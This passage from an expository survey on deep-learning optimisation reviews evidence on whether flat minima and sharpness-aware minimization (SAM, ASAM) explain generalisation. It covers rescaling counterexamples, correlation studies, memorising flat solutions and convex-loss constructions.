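Dinh and colleagues proved similar results for whole networks and for several definitions of flatness:

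- If the Hessian at a minimum is not zero, rescaling can make its largest eigenvalue as large as desired. In deeper networks, it can raise many eigenvalues at once.
- For worst-case sharpness within a fixed radius, rescaling can shrink the first layer until a permitted perturbation sets all its weights to zero. The network then gives the same output for every input, and the loss is high.
- Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's measure, the size of the connected low-loss region, is infinite at every minimum of such a network. All minima are then equally flat.

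They found no such counterexample for a version of Keskar and colleagues' measure that searches only a random subset of directions.

The proofs rule out a general law that sharper networks generalise worse. They are less relevant to networks produced by ordinary training, which rarely pushes one layer to become a hundred times larger than the next. Weight decay also discourages this imbalance, since the sum of squared weights is about 100 at (10, 0.1) and 2 at (1, 1). Dinh and colleagues accept that, among minima found by standard training, those that generalise well tend to be flatter, but they object to using flatness as the explanation until it is defined in a way that rescaling does not affect.

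### Adaptive sharpness and ASAM

One reply is to let each weight change in proportion to its size. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, define adaptive sharpness as

max over ‖T⁻¹ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) − L(w)

where T is a diagonal matrix containing the absolute values of the weights. The radius now limits relative changes. In the two-weight network, a radius of 0.05 allows both weights to grow by about 3.5%. Only the product uv affects the loss, so the rise is 0.005 at (1, 1) and also at (10, 0.1). Kwon and colleagues proved that adaptive sharpness stays the same under any rescaling that leaves the loss unchanged. Keskar and colleagues' measure came close to this in 2016, because its limits also grew with the size of each weight.

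Kwon and colleagues found that adaptive sharpness ranked networks by generalisation gap better than ordinary sharpness did. Across networks trained with different batch sizes, learning rates, weight decay and dropout, Kendall's τ between sharpness and the generalisation gap was 0.174 for ordinary sharpness and 0.636 for the adaptive version. The improvement was greatest when only weight decay varied, where τ rose from −0.297 to 0.534. Ordinary sharpness probably got the order wrong there because stronger weight decay leaves smaller weights, which a perturbation of fixed length disturbs more.

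Adaptive SAM (ASAM) builds this measure into training. It changes only the uphill move:

ε = ρ T² g / ‖T g‖

Each ASAM step still needs two gradients. In the two-weight network, ASAM's perturbation changes both weights by the same percentage, and the gradient at the perturbed point is parallel to the plain gradient. ASAM therefore does not tend to slide along the curve of equivalent networks. Kwon and colleagues plotted this on a similar function, where SAM moved toward the point with equal weights and ASAM stopped near where it first reached the minima. From one unbalanced starting point, SAM with a radius of 0.05 never settled in the valley.

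In the image experiments, SGD trained for twice as many epochs as the other two methods, so the comparison is at roughly equal computation:

| Accuracy | SGD | SAM | ASAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 75.2% | 75.9% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 81.6% | 83.4% | 83.7% |
| PyramidNet-272, CIFAR-100 | 88.9% | 89.4% | 89.9% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 75.8% | 76.4% | 76.6% |

ASAM beat SAM in all sixteen comparisons on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, by less than a point in fourteen of them. On a German-to-English translation task, it scored 35.0 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 34.8 for SAM and 34.9 for Adam. ASAM did worse than SAM when 80% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong (67.7% against 69.9%).

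The comparison favours ASAM somewhat, because Kwon and colleagues tuned its radius on CIFAR but took SAM's from Foret and colleagues. Still, ASAM's gain is consistent enough to suggest that SAM partly optimises for flatness that has no effect on predictions. ASAM is still in use, for example in *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, where Ueno, Hayashi and Kato (2026) apply it while removing 80–90% of a network's weights and increase the radius as more weights are removed.

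### Correlations in larger networks

Kwon's correlations, like the earlier ones from Jiang and colleagues, came from small-scale experiments. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues asked whether adaptive sharpness also predicts test error in transformers and fine-tuned models. They distinguished a strong hypothesis, that sharpness and test error are highly correlated, from a weak one, that the flattest models generalise well even if some sharp ones do too.

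Their main measure was worst-case adaptive sharpness, averaged over groups of 256 training examples. They also computed it after dividing the logits by their standard deviation, because adaptive sharpness can still fall without any change in the predicted labels. Once a classifier gets every training image right, multiplying its last layer by a constant greater than 1 makes it more confident, which moves both the loss and the sharpness towards zero.

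| Models compared | What varied between them | Relation between sharpness and test error |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Augmentation, weight decay, dropout, learning rate | Close to zero or negative |
| 72 versions of CLIP, an image model pretrained on captions, nearly all fine-tuned on ImageNet | Learning rate, epochs, weight decay, augmentation | Not predictive on ImageNet, negative on unfamiliar kinds of image |
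| 50 versions of the language model BERT fine-tuned on MNLI | Random seed only | At most 0.04 |
| ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 | Learning rate, SAM radius, mixup, augmentation | Strong within groups, weak or negative overall |
| Small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | The same | No strong positive relation, and as low as −0.68 |

A negative relation means that the flatter models made more errors. The ImageNet transformers had test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, and without the adjustment to the logits, the flattest models tended to have the highest errors. The BERT models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test sentences, but their errors ranged from 45% to 95% on one part of HANS, a test set with different kinds of sentence. Sharpness did not predict which models would fail there.

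The CIFAR-10 experiments tested two possible explanations for why the relation between flatness and test error had disappeared. The datasets may have been too large, or the ImageNet models may not have fitted their training data closely enough for curvature to dominate the measure. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNets and 200 transformers, kept only those with a training error of at most 1%, and tried twelve definitions of sharpness. Among ResNets with the same augmentation and the same use of mixup, flatter networks generalised better. Across these groups the relation was inconsistent, with τ at 0.30 in one comparison and −0.36 in another. Transformers with the same test error could differ tenfold in sharpness.

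Training settings often predicted test error better than sharpness did. Among the ImageNet transformers with the same dropout setting, those with stronger weight decay made fewer errors on unfamiliar images, but sharpness did not reflect this difference. Fine-tuning CLIP with a high learning rate produced flatter models, but it also damaged the features that CLIP had learned from its much larger pretraining set, so these models did worse on sketches and other unfamiliar images.

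The correlation between sharpness and test error can change sign, possibly because sharpness tends to fall as the learning rate rises, whatever the rate does to test error. When training a ResNet from scratch, a higher rate often lowers test error, so flatness appears to help. In fine-tuning, a higher rate can raise test error, so flatness appears harmful. Many earlier studies varied the learning rate, batch size or weight decay, all of which change the amount of noise in SGD, so a strong correlation between flatness and low test error in those studies may reflect only that noise.

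Andriushchenko and colleagues also give a case in which the right measure depends on the data. They return to the diagonal linear network, where each coefficient βᵢ is the product of two weights. With a suitable scaling of the perturbation, average-case adaptive sharpness is the sum of the absolute coefficients, and worst-case adaptive sharpness is the largest of them. Consider two solutions with four coefficients:

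| Coefficients | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 0.5 |

Average-case sharpness favours the sparse solution, which is likely to predict better if only one input matters. Worst-case sharpness is the better measure if all four inputs matter equally. In a test with 200 such networks and a sparse target, the appropriate measure reached a τ of about 0.8. Nobody knows which measure would be appropriate for a vision transformer on ImageNet.

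None of these comparisons tests SAM directly. Lowering sharpness could still help each network, even if differences in augmentation and learning rate hide the effect when networks are compared. But the results undermine the correlation that Foret and colleagues cited as a reason to penalise sharpness.

### Flat solutions that memorise

Dinh's examples are sharp networks that generalise well, so they leave open whether every network with the lowest possible sharpness also generalises well. Wen, Li and Ma show in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (2023) that the answer depends on small details of the architecture.

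Each input in the task is a list of d numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. The networks have two layers with ReLU units, the loss is the squared error, and sharpness is the trace of the Hessian. The researchers trained the networks using SAM with one example per step, which lowers the trace according to their earlier theorem. The experiments used d = 30 and 100 training examples.

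| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Does SAM generalise in experiments? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias terms | Yes | Yes |
| Bias terms in the first layer | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes, for suitable training sets | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

A bias is a constant b added to a unit's input, so that the unit computes ReLU(w·x + b). It allows the unit to be active for only one training example. Suppose inputs have 30 entries, each 1 or −1, and w is a copy of one training input. Then w·x is 30 for that input and at most 28 for any other, because changing one entry lowers the sum by 2. With b = −29, the unit outputs 1 for its own example and 0 for all other possible inputs. A hundred such units can store the labels of a hundred examples. On the remaining inputs, roughly a billion, the network outputs 0, which is never the right label.

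This network is useless on new data, but no network that fits the training set is flatter. When the squared error is zero on every example, the trace simplifies to

trace(H) = (2/n) Σ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²

where ∇f is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the weights. Only the training inputs appear in this formula, so behaviour elsewhere has no influence on it. Wen and colleagues proved that ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖² cannot be lower than 2√(d + 1) for a network with biases that fits these labels. The memorising network reaches this limit on every example if the two layers are scaled to balance each other. So does a network with four active units that computes the product of the first two inputs correctly everywhere. Both have a trace of about 22.3 when d is 30, and flatness gives no reason to prefer the good one.

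Without biases, this trick is impossible, because the boundary between a unit's active and inactive inputs must pass through the origin, and every unit with non-zero weights responds to at least a quarter of all possible inputs. A unit that fits one example therefore affects the predictions for many others. In this case, Wen and colleagues proved that low sharpness limits the network's complexity, and that the test error of the flattest solutions shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n.

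The experiments agree with the theory for these two networks. Without biases, both SAM and gradient descent with weight decay learned the task perfectly. With biases, SAM found a much flatter solution than gradient descent, as intended, but that solution performed much worse on new data, and SAM's test performance began to deteriorate after 4,000 epochs. Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation function gave the same pattern.

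The most surprising result comes from a simplified layer normalisation, which divides the outputs of the hidden units by their overall length. Memorising networks are again among the flattest solutions, but SAM generalised almost perfectly, even when Wen and colleagues capped the size of the first-layer weights to prevent SAM from lowering sharpness simply by enlarging them. Since good and bad solutions are equally flat here, something else about SAM's path must lead it to a good one. Wen and colleagues do not identify what that is, but SAM's effects on features and well-fitted examples during training are candidates.

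The task is artificial, and a network trained on 100 examples is very different from a ResNet trained on ImageNet. But the formula for the trace holds for any differentiable model that fits its training data exactly under squared loss. By itself, the trace at such a solution contains no information about inputs outside the training set, so any link with test error has to come from the architecture and the data.

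### Counterexamples with convex losses

Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2025), in *Flat Minima and Generalization*, later presented at ICML 2026, rule out the complicated loss surfaces of neural networks as the explanation for these failures by studying convex losses. A convex loss has no separate valleys, and plain gradient descent is known to generalise as well as possible in their setting. They also define flatness very strictly, requiring the loss to be exactly zero everywhere within a distance ρ of the minimum.

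Their first example works because some weights may never matter during training. With n training examples, the model has 2ⁿ weights that can be switched on or off and one that is always on. Every example z switches each of the others on or off with equal probability, and its loss is

f(w, z) = ½ max( √(Σ zᵢwᵢ² + w_last²) − ρ, 0 )²

where zᵢ is 1 if weight i is on and 0 if it is off. The chance that a given weight is off in all n examples is only 1 in 2ⁿ, but there are 2ⁿ such weights. With a probability of more than 63%, at least one of them is never on.

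Now let that unused weight be 1 and all others 0. The training loss is zero and stays zero for any change of length up to ρ, so this is a flat minimum. On new data, the weight is active half the time. With ρ = 0.5, the average test loss is 0.0625, however many training examples there are. Setting only the last weight to ρ gives a loss of zero on every possible example. But this point lies at the edge of the flat region, and moving it outwards by δ raises the loss by δ²/2, as steeply as the assumptions allow. This sharp minimum is therefore optimal, unlike the flat one. Setting all weights to zero would be both flat and optimal, so flatness does no harm here, but it doesn't distinguish good solutions from bad ones.

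A training method might avoid flat minima that have high test loss, so Schliserman and colleagues examined an idealised SAM that finds the exact worst point within its radius at every step. If that radius is slightly larger than ρ, the method can converge to a flat minimum whose test loss stays above a fixed constant. At each step, the worst perturbation involves a weight that has not moved yet, and the update pushes this weight in a direction that raises the loss on many new examples but on none of the training examples.

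Ordinary SAM, which perturbs along the gradient, can miss flat minima altogether. One example is a single weight w with the loss ½ max(0, w)², which is zero for all negative w. If training starts at w = 0, the gradient is zero and SAM never moves, even though a small step to the right would raise the loss and a flat minimum lies to the left. Starting at exactly zero is contrived, but a positive start hardly helps. SAM then stops as soon as it crosses zero, at a distance of less than ηρ_SAM, where η is the learning rate and ρ_SAM is SAM's radius. With η = 0.05, the worst loss within that radius is still more than 90% of its value at w = 0.

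SAM can also minimise the training loss and do badly on new data. Because it divides the gradient by its length, even a tiny gradient produces a full-size perturbation. Schliserman and colleagues built a loss in which each of these perturbations pushes SAM slightly along a new, misleading direction. After T steps, the excess test loss is of the order of η²ρ_SAM²T, which need not shrink as the training set grows. The proof covers only losses without a flat region, and it is an open question whether the same thing can happen when one exists.

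The constructions need far more weights than training examples. A model the size of WideResNet-28-10, with 36.5 million weights, would be large enough for the first construction with only 25 training examples, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000. The data are also designed to mislead, and the failure in test loss requires a fairly large radius. If SAM takes n steps on n examples with a radius of at most about 1/n, its guarantee matches that of gradient descent. The lay summary on the conference page of *Flat Minima and Generalization* therefore warns against concluding that flatness is useless. However, the results show that no proof can derive good generalisation from flatness alone, even for convex losses.

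### Becoming flat too early

Training can also reach a flat region before the network has learned anything. In *Flatland*, Galli, Fox and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers with gradient descent, setting the learning rate at each step close to the largest that still allowed convergence. Since λ_max tends to stay near 2/η, large steps push training into very flat regions. With K classes, a squared loss and a bias in the last layer, λ_max cannot fall below 2/K. Some runs reached this floor within 100 steps and then stayed at the accuracy of random guessing. In at least one layer, over 95% of the units output almost nothing, and the gradients of the hidden layers were too small for them to learn useful features. Keeping the learning rate below K let training pass through slightly sharper regions, and many of the failed runs then succeeded. The experiments used only 5,000 images per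 dataset, and the failures came from large steps, not from SAM. Training got stuck at saddle points with a high loss, so the results do not contradict a hypothesis about minima, but they do show that low sharpness indicates successful training only if the loss is also low.

### Three claims about SAM

The usual explanation of SAM combines three claims: it lowers sharpness, it lowers test error, and the lower sharpness causes the lower test error. Evidence for one claim is often presented as evidence for all three.

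SAM usually lowers sharpness, though Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams found exceptions. Part of the reduction may come from rebalancing between layers, which doesn't change the network's predictions. Measuring adaptive sharpness would exclude this part.

SAM's effect on test error can be measured without measuring curvature, so doubts about the flat-minimum hypothesis do not reduce the measured gains. SAM lowers test error for most image classifiers trained from scratch, but ordinary SAM does not lower it in language model pretraining.

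The causal claim is the weakest of the three. The generalisation bound is vacuous for real networks, so it cannot support the claim. The best evidence for the claim is that switching to SAM late in training lowered both curvature and test error. But SAM changes more than curvature, so something else may have lowered the error.

A better test is to rescale the weights, which changes sharpness alone and leaves test error exactly the same. The claim that lower sharpness causes lower test error is therefore false as a general rule when sharpness is measured by λ_max, the trace or the worst case within a fixed radius.

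*Normalization Layers Are All That Sharpness-Aware Minimization Needs* (2023) reports that, in almost all settings, models generalised better when SAM perturbed only the weights of the normalisation layers, typically less than 0.1% of the total, than when it perturbed all weights. This version reduced sharpness less than full SAM, which suggests that lower sharpness is not the main cause of SAM's gains. Perturbing an equally sparse selection of other weights did not work as well, so the benefit does not come from sparsity alone.

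Some measure that is unaffected by rescaling and suited to the architecture and data may still explain part of SAM's benefit, as the sum of absolute coefficients does for sparse problems in the diagonal network. Until someone finds such a measure for large networks, a low λ_max is a poor reason to expect a lower test error, and anyone choosing between SAM and another optimiser has to compare their errors on held-out data.
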